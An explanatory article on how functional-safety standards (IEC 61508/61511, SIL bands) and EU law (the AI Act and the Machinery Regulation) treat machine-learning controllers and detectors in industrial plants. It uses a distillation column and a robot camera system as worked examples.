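# Regulating machine learning components in industrial control loops

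## Control loops, safety systems and what a trained model changes

Factories and process plants run on control loops, which measure a quantity in a machine or plant, compare it with the value the operators want, and adjust the equipment to close the gap. Traditionally, an engineer specifies in advance how the adjustment works. With machine learning, a computer derives this from data, producing a trained model. EU product law and the international standards for functional safety (the part of safety that depends on protective equipment working correctly when needed) took shape around control methods specified by engineers. This causes much of the difficulty in regulating trained models.

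### Control and protection

Take a tank that has to stay at 80 °C. A sensor measures the temperature. A controller compares the reading with the setpoint, which is the wanted value, and computes a correction. An actuator, here a steam valve, carries the correction out. The plant, which in control engineering means whatever the loop acts on, warms or cools in response, and the sensor takes the next reading. The commonest industrial controller computes its command *u* from the error *e* (setpoint minus measurement) like this:

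u = Kp · e + Ki · ∫ e dt + Kd · de/dt

The three terms of a PID controller respond to the present error, the accumulated error and how fast the error is changing. An engineer tunes the three constants, and anyone can read them afterwards. Even with a controller this simple, the temperature overshoots and swings back and forth if the constants are too large for a slow plant.

A *learned controller* is a trained model whose output sets, or directly changes, an actuator or a setpoint in such a loop. It may have thousands or millions of parameters, all set by training, in place of three constants. Errors cause more trouble in a loop than in a task such as labelling separate photographs, because a controller's output changes the plant and therefore the controller's own next inputs. One bad command can push the plant towards conditions absent from the training data, where the next command is likely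 to be worse.

Process plants therefore don't rely on control alone. The *basic process control system* (BPCS) keeps the plant at its operating point. A separate *safety instrumented system* (SIS), made up of sensors, logic and valves, brings the plant to a safe state when ordinary control has failed. Each action it takes to prevent or reduce a specified risk, such as closing a valve at high pressure, is called a safety function. According to Rausand in *Reliability of Safety Systems*, the two main jobs of an SIS are to act when a predefined deviation occurs and to stay inactive otherwise.

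IEC 61511, from the International Electrotechnical Commission, is the process industry's standard for these systems. Its first edition (IEC, 2003) requires designers to make the BPCS separate and independent enough that it cannot compromise the SIS, unless they build the BPCS to the safety standard. The two systems may exchange operating data. They may even share devices if the designers can show that a BPCS failure leaves the safety functions intact.

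The rule is meant to prevent common cause failure. Suppose the controller and the emergency shutdown both depend on one pressure transmitter, and it sticks at a low reading. The controller adds heat because the pressure looks low, and the shutdown never triggers for the same reason. The same fault has caused the emergency and disabled the response to it. The second edition, IEC's *Functional safety* (2016), still has a clause on preventing such failures.

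### Examples A and B

**Example A** is a distillation column, a tall vessel that separates a liquid mixture by boiling it. Steam heats the liquid at the base, and a condenser at the top turns the rising vapour back into liquid. A learned controller uses temperatures, pressures and the feed rate to set the steam flow. If it sets the flow too high, vapour forms faster than the condenser can remove it, and the pressure climbs. The hazard is overpressure, which can rupture the vessel and release its hot and often flammable contents. The learned controller belongs to the BPCS. A separate SIS reads its own pressure transmitters and shuts off the steam at a fixed limit (engineers call this a trip). *AI and Functional safety* (Myklebust, Lundteigen and Flehmig, 2024) explains an SIS using a similar arrangement of pressure measurements on a vessel, a programmable safety controller running if-then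 logic, and a shutdown valve.

**Example B** is a robot arm working in a factory area without a fence. Cameras cover the floor around it, and a trained model classifies each image as containing a person or not. When the model detects a person, a safety circuit stops the arm. The robot's ordinary motion controller does everything else. The camera system fails dangerously if a person walks in and the arm keeps moving, and fails safely if the arm stops for a shadow. But if false stops happen fifty times a day, the factory's staff will soon want to switch the system off.

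The model in Example A can cause the emergency but has no role in the response, while the model in Example B is part of the response. The legal category of "safety component" depends heavily on this distinction, as does nearly every technical requirement.

The examples also differ in how often the protection has to act. Each such occasion is a demand. Intertek's *How End-Product Applications and Standard Requirements Determine Functional Safety* (2026) lists the three modes of operation in IEC 61508, the general functional safety standard that IEC 61511 adapts for process plants:

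- In low-demand mode, the function acts only on demand, and demands come no more than once a year.
- In high-demand mode, the function also acts only on demand, but demands come more than once a year.
- In continuous mode, the function holds the equipment in a safe state as part of normal operation.

The Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU, 2025) gives the same once-a-year boundary for IEC 61511. The pressure trip in Example A is a low-demand function as long as steam control is reasonably good. The camera system in Example B is a high-demand function because people may walk up to the robot several times a shift.

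A trip can change from low-demand to high-demand mode even if nobody modifies it. The Institution of Engineering and Technology (IET), a British professional body, warns in *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024) that an AI system may itself increase the number of demands on a safety system. Suppose the learned controller in Example A saves energy by running the column nearer its pressure limit, and the trip starts to act three times a year. The trip is now a high-demand function, and its designers' calculations no longer apply.

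### Random failure, systematic failure and the SIL bands

Functional safety engineers sort failures by cause. A *random hardware failure* comes from physical degradation, such as a spring corroding or a relay contact welding shut. Engineers can't predict when a given relay will fail, but a large population of relays fails at a fairly steady rate, which they can use in calculations. A *systematic failure* comes from a mistake in specification, design or data, and it recurs under the same conditions until someone corrects the mistake. If an engineer sets a trip's pressure limit too high, the trip will act too late every time, even on a new computer running the same program.

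The standards use two measures for random failures, and Lundteigen and Rausand explain why both are needed in *Demand Modes and Performance Measures for Reliability*. A low-demand function can remain broken for months without harm if no demand occurs, so the useful measure is the average probability that it is in a failed state when a demand arrives. This is called the average probability of failure on demand (PFDavg). When demands are frequent or constant, a dangerous failure may lead directly to a hazardous event, so the useful measure is the average frequency of dangerous failure per hour (PFH). Lundteigen and Rausand ask whether a split at exactly one demand a year is reasonable, and whether high-demand and continuous functions should share a measure.

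Suppose a single shut-off valve suffers hidden dangerous failures at a constant rate λ per hour, and technicians test it every τ hours. The chance that the valve has failed rises from about zero just after a test to about λτ just before the next, so its average probability of failure on demand (PFDavg) is roughly λτ/2. With one hidden failure per million hours and a yearly test (8,760 hours), PFDavg is about 0.0044, or one failure in about 230 demands, and testing twice as often would halve it.

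The standards divide both measures into four bands, the *safety integrity levels* (SIL). The bands below are from Lundteigen and Rausand's *Concepts and Requirements*. The right-hand column restates the least strict limit of each band, using their approximation of 10,000 hours to a year.

| Level | PFDavg (low demand) | PFH (high demand or continuous) | Weaker edge of the band |
|---|---|---|---|
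| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 1 failure in 10,000 demands, or in 10,000 years |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1 failure in 1,000 demands, or in 1,000 years |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 1 failure in 100 demands, or in 100 years |
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 1 failure in 10 demands, or in 10 years |

The valve in the calculation falls in the SIL 2 band. A real safety function also includes transmitters and a logic unit, whose failure probabilities add to the valve's. According to Lundteigen and Rausand, process plants mostly use SIL 1 and SIL 2 for shutdown functions and keep SIL 3 for a last line of protection, such as isolating an oil well. Critical railway signalling often needs SIL 4.

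Meeting the target for PFDavg or PFH is not enough to earn a SIL, because these measures mainly cover hardware. In the 2003 text, IEC took the view that systematic failures cannot be statistically quantified because the events that lead to them are hard to predict. A SIL therefore also brings requirements on how people work. Software developers choose from lists of techniques such as semi-formal specification, modular design, restricted programming languages and various kinds of testing. Lundteigen and Rausand explain that the hardware, the software and the wider engineering process must each meet the required level before anyone can claim it.

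Nearly all failures of a trained model are systematic. If the model in Example B misses a worker who is kneeling behind a pallet, it will miss that worker again when given the same image, and so will every other copy of the model. The most likely cause is that the training images included too few kneeling people, which is as much a design mistake as a wrong pressure limit. IET therefore treats the quality and completeness of data sets as a potentially significant source of systematic failure.

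An engineer can still calculate a PFH for the cameras and the processor, but it does not include the chance that the model misses a kneeling worker. Suppose Example B needs SIL 2 and people enter the area 5,000 times a year. One missed person in a hundred years would be one miss in 500,000 entries, and an engineer cannot get the model's miss rate from a table of component failure rates.

### What certification of conventional logic assumes

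IET describes the traditional safety argument as a proof that a system operates deterministically and that it is safe across all its functions. The pressure trip in Example A shows how assessors become convinced of this.

A safety function starts as a written rule, such as "if two of the three pressure transmitters read above the limit, close the steam valve within two seconds." For a safety instrumented system (SIS), the IEC asked for a specification with trip points, response times, the safe state and the logical or mathematical relation between inputs and outputs. A programmer then builds the function, usually in a language such as function block diagrams, which has a limited vocabulary so that process engineers can read it too. A reviewer can trace each block to a sentence in the specification, and each sentence to a hazard. A tester can try all eight combinations of high and low readings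 from the three transmitters.

Once the trip is in service, nobody alters it without analysing the effects of the change and getting approval. IEC states in a note to its definition of the software life cycle that software cannot be maintained, only modified.

Certification of this kind assumes a written specification, code that people can trace to it, behaviour they can review, and no change without approval. Training a model undermines the first three assumptions, even if the model never changes again.

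A *frozen model* is one whose parameters do not change after it is installed. The requirement for such a model is still easy to write down: stop the arm when a person enters the area. IET points out that the user's requirement does not depend on the technology. The next level of detail is missing, because nobody can write rules that define a person in terms of pixels. That is why a model is trained, and the training images replace the detailed specification. Myklebust and colleagues call this indirect implementation of a specification.

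Conventional specifications have gaps too. IET's example is the rule that a vehicle shall not pass a red light, which fails when the signal is broken or a police officer waves traffic through. But when such a gap makes conventional logic go wrong, an engineer can find the line responsible.

A trained model weakens traceability as well as the specification. Assessors can treat the training program and the code that runs the finished model as ordinary software, and IET makes the same point about a neural network's learning algorithm. But the parameters are harder to trace, because no individual parameter corresponds to "kneeling person" in the way that a function block corresponds to "two out of three".

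Some trained models are much easier to review than others, so the label "machine learning" is too coarse to show how far people can review a component's behaviour. A learned controller for Example A might be a linear formula with six fitted coefficients, which an engineer can read as easily as the three constants of a conventional controller. An engineer cannot read a deep neural network with millions of parameters this way, and there are far too many possible input images for a tester to try them all.

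A frozen trained network is a long, fixed sequence of arithmetic, so the same input gives the same output unless its designers add random sampling or the hardware varies the order of the operations. Myklebust and colleagues list non-deterministic output among the typical challenges of AI components, which can mislead when the model is frozen. People do lose the ability to predict, without running the model, what it will do with an input that nobody has tried.

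A frozen model has a version number, the tests apply to exactly that version, and engineers can manage changes to it under the same procedure as for any other program. It can still go wrong through drift, a growing mismatch between the model and the plant it acts on, for instance when the column's heating surfaces foul.

*Continuing learning* means changes to a model's parameters based on data gathered while it is in service. If those changes take effect without a fresh assessment, the approval no longer describes the installed system, because the plant is running parameters the assessor never tested. Two robot cells bought with the same certificate may behave differently after a month because their models have learned from different people walking past. Periodic proof tests also lose some of their meaning, since they are meant to let technicians restore a system to its designed functionality,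 and a model that keeps changing has no fixed design to return to. The consequences are much milder if engineers collect the data, retrain the model away from the plant, test the new version and then install it, because each version is then a frozen model and each replacement is a modification that somebody can approve or refuse.

All of this matters more for Example B than for Example A. The change procedures of IEC 61511 apply to the SIS, and the steam controller is outside it, provided that the two are really separate. The controller's parameters could then change every night without altering the trip. Those changes could still affect how often the trip has to act, and the trip's specification has to state an assumed demand rate. Myklebust and colleagues expect that trained models will rarely be used within the SIS. For those cases, they outline extra steps for preparing data, training,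 validating the trained model, monitoring its inputs and outputs, and deciding when to retrain. They note that existing functional safety standards do not cover these phases.

### CE marking and voluntary standards

EU product laws set *essential requirements*, for example that a fault in a machine's control system must not lead to a hazardous situation, but generally don't prescribe how to engineer a product to meet them. The manufacturer assesses the product against these requirements, compiles the technical documentation, signs a declaration of conformity and affixes the CE marking. The marking is the manufacturer's own statement that the product meets the EU rules that require the marking, and no authority awards it. For some higher-risk products, the manufacturer must also involve a *notified body*, an independent organisation that a member state has designated to assess products under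 EU law. *Harmonised standards*, which are European standards cited in the EU's Official Journal, supply the technical detail. Following them is optional, but a manufacturer who follows one gains a legal presumption of conformity with the requirements the standard covers. A manufacturer who takes another route must show by other means that the product meets the requirements.

IEC standards do not have this legal effect on their own. In the foreword to *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), a draft part of the next IEC 61508, IEC describes its publications as recommendations and says that independent certification bodies, not IEC itself, attest conformity. The consultancy Gofore (2025) notes that IEC 61508 is not harmonised under any EU directive, although developers of complex safety electronics use it widely and often have firms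 such as the German TÜVs assess their components against it. The maker of the camera system in Example B could therefore hold a SIL 2 certificate under IEC 61508 and still have to do the whole legal assessment, using the certificate as one piece of evidence. The edition in force dates from 2010. Voting on the third edition closed on 13 November 2026, according to IEC (2026), and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* expects publication in early 2027.

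## Deciding whether the learned component counts as a safety component

Two EU laws define "safety component" differently: the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI systems, and the Machinery Regulation, which covers the design and construction of machines. *Verschlankung des AI Acts* (2025), a position paper from ZVEI, Germany's electrical and digital industry association, correctly points out that the same product with the same risk assessment can be a safety component under one law and not under the other. This is true of the robot cameras in Example B if the robot's manufacturer builds them in rather than buying them.

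Under the AI Act, a safety component counts as a high-risk system only if the law covering the product also requires a third-party conformity assessment.

### The AI Act: purpose or consequence

The current wording dates from July 2026, when the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act. Under Article 3(14), a component is a safety component if either of these is true:

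- It fulfils a safety function, which means that its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property.
- Its failure or malfunction endangers people's health and safety or property.

The provider (roughly, the company that develops the AI system and puts it on the market) sets the intended purpose in its instructions, technical documentation and sales material. It has much less control over the second condition, which depends on what happens when the component goes wrong.

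The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) gives the most detailed official reading of both conditions. The draft calls for some caution because it dates from May, before the amendment, and quotes the old definition. According to the general chapter, the Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026), the guidelines are not binding and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded gives the end of 2026 as the target date for the final version.

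The Commission reads "safety function" broadly, to include stopping a machine, detecting abnormal behaviour, supervising another system that performs a safety function, and predicting maintenance needs where missed maintenance could hurt someone. For example, a model might track how long the shut-off valve in Example A takes to close and predict when the valve will start to stick. If its provider sells it for this purpose, the model fulfils a safety function even though it never moves the valve.

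The second condition covers crashes and wrong answers, but the European Commission also includes false alarms, missed detections, late outputs, unstable performance and drift. A frozen model that worked well when installed can therefore malfunction in the legal sense because the plant around it has changed. The Commission describes endangerment as "an increase in hazard", for instance when an AI system puts a product into an unsafe state, keeps it there or blocks a protective response. Purely financial loss and inconvenience don't count as endangerment.

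One example in the draft, an AI system that tunes combustion in a household gas appliance, is close to a learned controller. Its purpose is to save energy, which is not a safety function, but it is still a safety component if the appliance's design means that a failure could produce carbon monoxide or cause an explosion or fire. A system that only schedules heating around a family's habits is not a safety component, since the worst outcome of a failure is a cold house or a higher bill.

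### What the 2026 amendment changed

The amendment kept the second condition from the old Article 3(14) unchanged. The old article had left "safety function" undefined, so the amendment added the definition by intended purpose, which matches how the Commission had read the term in May. In recital 7, one of the explanatory paragraphs that open an EU law, the European Union explained that providers could not tell from the old definition whether it covered their systems, and that it risked classifying more systems as high-risk than the level of risk justified.

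The amendment also added two paragraphs to Article 6. Paragraph 1a excludes AI systems used solely for non-safety aspects of functions such as user assistance, performance optimisation, automation and quality control. Under paragraph 1b, however, a system is a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety, even if paragraph 1a would otherwise exclude it.

Paragraph 1a seems to exclude a learned controller that adjusts a column's steam flow to save energy, because its purpose is optimisation, but paragraph 1b seems to include it because too much steam can rupture the column. The word "notwithstanding" gives 1b priority, so the provider must consider the consequences of failure before relying on the exclusion.

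Read literally, 1a then makes very little difference. If a failure would endanger people, 1b includes the system. If it would endanger neither people nor property, an optimiser never met the definition in Article 3(14). So 1a changes the outcome only when a failure would endanger property alone, which Article 3(14) mentions and 1b does not. For example, a learned controller that could wreck an unattended compressor but could not hurt anyone meets the definition, but 1a excludes it and 1b does not reverse the exclusion. It is hard to tell whether the legislators intended this. A court might treat "health and safety" in 1b as shorthand for the longer phrase in the definition, in which case 1a would change no outcomes.

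The two paragraphs seem to have been added to the draft late. The Council of the EU's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026), which collects governments' comments from early March, shows a draft that amended only paragraph 4 of Article 6. That paragraph concerns a different group of AI systems.

VDMA, the German machinery manufacturers' association, wanted the AI Act to adopt a condition from the Machinery Regulation: the product must be able to function without the component, or with a normal component in its place. This might have excluded many ordinary controllers, however dangerous their failures, because a distillation column, for example, cannot run unless something sets the steam. The effect is uncertain because VDMA attached the condition to the definition of a safety function, and a court could have applied it only to components that qualify by fulfilling one.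 VDMA's wording also left out property, but the legislators kept property in Article 3(14) and did not add the condition.

The unions worry about the opposite outcome. In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, written for the European Trade Union Confederation, Ståhl and Romani (2026) warn that any further narrowing could push systems such as AI-supported braking out of the high-risk category. Their example is a forklift that uses AI to detect an imminent collision and apply the emergency brake. The present definition covers that system as long as its provider says it is meant to prevent collisions. But a provider could sell much the same system as driver assistance, and its classification would then depend on the second condition.

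The AI Act's definition of "safety component" still matters for machinery, even though the amendment removed machinery from most of the Act, because the Commission has to write AI requirements into the Machinery Regulation for systems that Article 6(1) of the AI Act classifies as high-risk. The list of provisions that continue to apply to machinery includes Article 6(1) but omits paragraphs 1a and 1b, as well as Article 3(14), which contains the definition. Nobody can apply Article 6(1) without a definition of its main term, so the sensible reading is probably that all three omitted provisions still guide its interpretation.

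### The Machinery Regulation: every condition at once

To count as a safety component under Article 3(3) of the European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), a component must meet several conditions. It may be physical or digital, including software.

| | AI Act, Article 3(14) | Machinery Regulation, Article 3(3) |
|---|---|---|
| How the conditions combine | Either safety purpose or dangerous failure is enough | The component must meet all of them |
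| Safety function | Depends on the provider's intended purpose | The component's maker must have designed or intended it for one |
| Harm from failure | To people's health and safety, or to property | To people's safety |
| Separate sale | Irrelevant | The component must reach the market independently |
| Role in normal operation | Irrelevant | The product can function without it, or with a normal component instead |

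Article 3(4) defines a safety function as one that serves a protective measure meant to eliminate a risk or, where that is impossible, reduce it, and whose failure could increase that risk. The words "designed or intended" in Article 3(3) make it harder for a manufacturer to avoid classification as a safety component through careful marketing. A manufacturer would struggle to argue that a camera system with a certified stop output and no other plausible use was not designed for safety.

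A component counts as a safety component under Article 3(3) only if it is independently placed on the market. If a specialist firm sells the camera system in Example B to robot manufacturers, the system is a safety component. The European Union treats safety components as products in their own right, so the firm must show that the system complies before selling it. If a robot manufacturer instead trains the same model itself and ships it inside the finished robot cell, the model is not a safety component, even though it does the same job and can fail in the same way. The Regulation still applies to the model, because the manufacturer has to assess the complete machine with the model in it.

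The condition about normal operation distinguishes components that protect people from components the machine needs to run. A press can stamp metal without its light curtain, so the light curtain meets the condition. The motor that drives the press does not, even though a motor fault could hurt someone. Learned controllers are harder to classify. A machine may need something to regulate its speed, but a conventional controller could often replace the learned one. Article 3 does not define a "normal component", so a manufacturer could argue either way. The argument rarely matters, because a controller that only regulates speed has no safety function and therefore isn't a safety component in either case.

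### Hard cases

The table applies both definitions to the two running examples and to three other arrangements. A distillation column has no moving parts, so the Machinery Regulation would not normally cover it. For comparison, the right-hand entries show the result if the equipment were a machine, such as a compressor.

| Case | AI Act | Machinery Regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Example A with an independent trip | Depends on whether the trip counts | No |
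| Example A with no other protection | Yes | Probably not |
| Learned soft sensor feeding a trip | Yes | Yes, if sold separately for that purpose |
| Model that advises an operator on saving energy | Depends on whether the operator counts | No |
| Model that warns an operator of danger | Yes | Arguable, and only if sold separately |
| Example B | Yes | Yes if sold separately, no if built in |

**Example B** is easy to classify under the AI Act. The European Commission lists almost the same vision system among its examples of a safety function. Example B also meets the second condition, because the arm keeps moving if the system fails to detect a person.

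**Example A with no other protection** is also clear under the AI Act. An uncontrolled rise in pressure could kill someone, so 1b applies even if the manual describes the controller only as an energy saver. The machinery definition is less certain. An optimiser has no protective purpose, which suggests that it falls outside the definition. But if the designers know that nothing else limits the pressure and rely on the controller to do so, they have given it a protective purpose. In functional safety terms, it would then be performing a continuous-mode safety function. It would still have to meet the conditions on separate sale and normal operation.

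A **soft sensor** is a model that uses other measurements to estimate a quantity that can't be measured directly or quickly enough. Suppose a model estimates the hottest temperature inside a reactor from readings at the wall, and a conventional trip shuts off the feed when the estimate passes a limit. The trip logic may be simple and certified, but it relies on the estimate. If the estimate is 40 °C too low, the trip stays inactive while the reactor overheats. This error blocks a protective response, which the Commission gives as one example of endangerment.

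Soft sensors are often difficult to classify because the vendor and the plant intend different uses. A vendor may sell the model for process monitoring, and a plant engineer may later connect it to the trip. The vendor never intended a safety function, but the second condition now applies to the model as installed. Where the AI Act's provider duties apply in full, a company that changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes over as its provider. Under the amended EU rules, the original vendor normally has to help the new provider with documentation and technical access, unless it clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. A plant engineer should therefore check the vendor's terms before connecting anything to the trip.

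### Whether other protection counts

Suppose the learned controller in Example A holds the steam valve wide open. The pressure climbs, an independent trip shuts off the steam, and nobody is hurt. The wording does not settle whether the controller's failure endangered anyone.

The controller is a safety component if it is assessed on its own, without counting the trip. The European Commission supports this reading by defining endangerment as an increase in hazard and by including systems that influence hazardous processes. A column above its pressure limit is arguably in an unsafe state even if the trip ends that state within seconds.

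The alternative is to take the trip into account first and then ask what danger remains. Parts of the same draft support this. The gas appliance example depends on how the manufacturer designed the product, and an independent cut-off is part of a product's design. The Commission also says that the danger must be more than a theoretical possibility "in the product context", and it lists system architecture among the key evidence. It would be strange to examine the architecture but ignore the trip, which exists to deal with this failure.

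Some danger remains even when the trip is counted, because the shut-off valve in the earlier calculation fails in about one demand in 230. Suppose the learned controller drives the pressure to the limit once a year, every such excursion would rupture an unprotected column, and the rest of the trip never fails. The column would then rupture about once in 230 years instead of once a year. Whether the controller's failure still "would endanger" people at that rate is a question of degree, and neither the definition nor the draft gives a threshold.

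The case for taking the trip into account seems somewhat stronger. Ignoring it would make nearly every learned controller on a hazardous process a safety component, which fits badly with recital 7's aim of narrowing the category. But the case is much weaker if the provider does not supply the trip as part of the product. A software vendor may sell the same controller to plants with and without a trip, and it has to classify the controller before it knows which kind of plant will use it. A cautious vendor would either make an independent trip a written condition of use or treat the controller as a safety component from the start. A trip that shares a pressure transmitter with the controller is not independent, so it should not count, whether or not the provider supplies it.

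A model that only advises an operator is not a learned controller, because the operator changes the setpoint, but it raises the same problem with a person in place of the trip. If the model is meant to warn of rising pressure, it performs a safety function under the Commission's reading, which includes monitoring and detection and does not require the system to act. If it is meant to suggest cheaper steam settings, 1a appears to exclude it as user assistance, unless bad advice would endanger someone. An operator with an hour to think and an independent pressure gauge may well catch a bad suggestion, but one who has ten seconds to respond and has accepted two hundred good suggestions in a row is a weak safeguard.

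In the unions' forklift example, as Ståhl and Romani describe it, the AI misses a pedestrian and the driver brakes just in time. If a driver's reaction counts as other protection, a manufacturer that sells the system as driver assistance could argue that a failure of the AI endangers nobody. The unions could reasonably reply that, under the Commission's draft, endangerment includes letting a product remain in an unsafe state, and that a forklift heading for a pedestrian is in an unsafe state until somebody brakes.

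## Finding which EU law applies and from when

A learned component can be a safety component under the AI Act and still have no high-risk duties under it. The duties depend on which product the component belongs to, which EU law covers that product and, in a few industries, who operates the plant. A manufacturer or plant operator can settle this by answering four questions in order:

1. Is the AI system a safety component of a product that one of the laws in Annex I of the AI Act covers, or is it such a product itself?
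2. Does that law require a third-party conformity assessment of the product?
3. Is the law in Section A or Section B of Annex I?
4. Is the system a safety component in critical infrastructure, such as the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity?

Questions 1 and 2 come from Article 6(1), and a system is high-risk on this route only if both answers are yes. Question 3 determines whether the high-risk duties apply directly from the AI Act or through the product law. Question 4 comes from Annex III, point 2, which is a separate route to high-risk status, so it needs an answer even if the answer to question 1 or 2 is no.

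### The product and its third-party assessment

Annex I lists laws rather than products, and the European Commission notes in its draft guidelines that Article 6(1) does not bring any new products under those laws. In a process plant, EU law on pressure equipment covers a distillation column as something a manufacturer sells, but it does not cover every program in the control room. If an engineering firm sells the column and its learned controller as one pressure assembly, the controller is part of a regulated product. But if the plant's own engineers train a controller and run it on the existing control computers, it may not be a component of any regulated product.

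The Commission's test is whether the system is part of a regulated product or is intended to be. So a vendor cannot avoid Article 6(1) just by selling the controller separately, as an add-on, a software update or a remote service.

EU product laws use a common set of assessment procedures called modules. In module A, the manufacturer checks its own design and production. In most of the others, a notified body examines the design, the production or both. If a law lets the manufacturer use module A without conditions, the product does not need a third-party assessment, so an AI system inside it is not high-risk under Article 6(1).

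Some laws allow module A only if the manufacturer applies harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements. The Commission considers that such a law "requires" a third-party assessment, even though a manufacturer who follows the standards does not need a notified body. In its view, the manufacturer's choice of procedure does not affect the classification. If it did, two identical products could fall into different risk categories because their manufacturers had chosen different procedures.

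Under Article 43(3) as amended in July 2026, however, high-risk status does not by itself oblige a manufacturer to hire a notified body. A manufacturer of a Section A product can keep using module A where the product law offers it, but must then also apply harmonised standards or *common specifications* (technical rules adopted by the Commission) for all the AI requirements. This option may be of little use at first, because legislators gave late standards as one reason for postponing the high-risk rules.

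Under a new paragraph 1c in Article 6, a product does not meet the condition if it needs a third-party assessment only because of risks that do not affect health and safety, such as radio interference. A wireless temperature transmitter will therefore not make a learned controller high-risk just because the transmitter contains a radio.

### Section A, Section B and the move of machinery

The AI Act's high-risk requirements apply directly to products in Section A, alongside the product law. The Act mostly does not apply to products in Section B, so the requirements bind those manufacturers only if the product law includes them.

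Machinery was in Section A until the European Union moved it to Section B in 2026. Parliament adopted its position on the amending regulation on 16 June and the Council followed on 29 June. The regulation entered into force on 27 July, six days before the first high-risk duties were due to apply.

Pressure equipment and equipment for explosive atmospheres remain in Section A of Annex I. The original Section A listed explosive-atmosphere equipment as point 5 and pressure equipment as point 7, and the amendment deletes only point 1, machinery. The amendment also adds a list of codes for the notified bodies that will assess AI systems, with one code for each of points 2 to 12, which confirms that points 5 and 7 remain.

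One plant can therefore fall under two regimes. Suppose a chemical company buys three AI systems from the same vendor. The first predicts runaway pressure in a reactor and triggers a shutdown, the second monitors gas concentrations in an explosive atmosphere and can also trigger one, and the third stops a compressor when its vibration becomes dangerous. The first two are close to examples in the Commission's draft and belong to Section A. The third belongs to Section B because a compressor is a machine. If all three products need third-party assessment, the vendor has to follow the AI Act for the first two systems and the Machinery Regulation for the third, even if the same team trained all three in the same way.

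Under the amended Article 2(2), only these parts of the AI Act apply to high-risk AI systems in machinery:

- Article 6(1), which classifies them as high-risk.
- Article 60a, which lets member states permit tests in real-world conditions before the manufacturer has shown conformity. The manufacturer must first agree a testing plan with the authority.
- Articles 102 to 112, which amend other EU laws, set transitional rules and provide for reviews of the Act.
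- Articles 57 to 59, on regulatory sandboxes (supervised trials of new systems), but only once the product law has taken over the high-risk requirements.

None of these provisions tells a robot manufacturer what its training data must contain or what its system must log.

Manufacturers of Section A products may also get some relief. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must adopt delegated acts specifying where duties under the AI Act can be limited because a Section A law already gives equivalent or better protection.

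### The duties that machinery will take over

The amended Article 8 of the Machinery Regulation requires the Commission to adopt delegated acts that add AI requirements to Annex III, which contains the Regulation's essential health and safety requirements. The acts must apply by 2 August 2028. They must reflect Articles 8 to 15 of the AI Act (Chapter III, Section 2) and four further articles. The right-hand column shows roughly what each duty would mean for the camera system in Example B.

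| AI Act | Duty | In Example B |
|---|---|---|
| Article 9 | Manage risks throughout the system's life | Identify the danger of missing a kneeling worker and reduce it |
| Article 10 | Use training, validation and test data of adequate quality | Include the postures, clothing and lighting found in factories |
| Article 11 | Keep technical documentation that demonstrates compliance | Describe the model, its data and its test results |
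| Articles 12 and 19 | Make the system log events, and keep the logs | Record detections, stops and camera faults |
| Article 13 | Give users the information they need | State the distances and light levels at which detection works |
| Article 14 | Allow effective human oversight | Let a supervisor see the system's status and stop the arm |
| Article 15 | Achieve suitable accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Limit missed detections, including with a dirty lens or a tampered image |
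| Article 17 | Run a quality management system | Control how staff collect images, train models and release versions |
| Article 72 | Monitor the system after sale | Collect evidence of missed people from customers |
| Article 73 | Report serious incidents | Tell the authorities if a missed detection injures someone |

Articles 9 to 15 should fit into the Machinery Regulation fairly easily, because most of them concern the product and its documents. Articles 17, 72 and 73 are harder to fit because they concern how a company behaves, partly after it has sold the machine, whereas Annex III contains requirements for design and construction. The amendment lets the Commission change only Annex III, so the Commission will have to express a duty to report accidents as a health and safety requirement for a machine, or find some other way to "reflect" it.

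Article 26 of the AI Act is not on the list. It sets duties for organisations that use high-risk systems, which in Example B means the factory. These duties will apply to an AI system on a pressure vessel but not to one on a robot, although EU law on work equipment still binds the factory as an employer.

To be sure of meeting the 2028 deadline, the Commission would have to notify Parliament and the Council of a delegated act by about the beginning of April that year, because either can object within two months or extend that period by another two. Manufacturers would then have four months to adapt to the final text, unless the Commission finishes well ahead of time. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), an explanation from a French organisation that follows occupational safety in Europe, still described the acts in August 2026 as future measures whose content would decide how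 effective the new arrangement is.

Article 20(10) of the Machinery Regulation temporarily makes up for missing standards. If a high-risk AI system complies with the relevant harmonised standards or common specifications under the AI Act, authorities must presume that it meets the Machinery Regulation's essential requirements "as regards high-risk AI systems". The presumption lasts until standards or common specifications on high-risk AI exist under the Machinery Regulation itself. It may therefore continue long after the delegated acts apply, although EUROGIP describes it as a solution for the period before they are adopted. Before then it probably has little practical effect, because the delegated acts will add the AI requirements to Annex III. The presumption also does not cover the rest of the machine, so a robot manufacturer who follows an AI standard must still show that the arm's brakes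 work.

### The dispute over the move

Manufacturers were concerned about duplicate assessments. According to EUROGIP, a manufacturer might have had to assess an AI safety component under the AI Act and then assess the complete machine, including that component, under the Machinery Regulation. The legislators cautiously accepted this concern in recital 42, writing that applying both laws "might lead to overlaps".

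For Section A products, the AI Act already makes its requirements part of the assessment under the product law, and manufacturers can combine their risk management and quality systems. The European Commission describes the result as a single compliance framework. A machine manufacturer in Section A would therefore have faced one assessment against two sets of rules, which weakens the complaint about two separate assessments.

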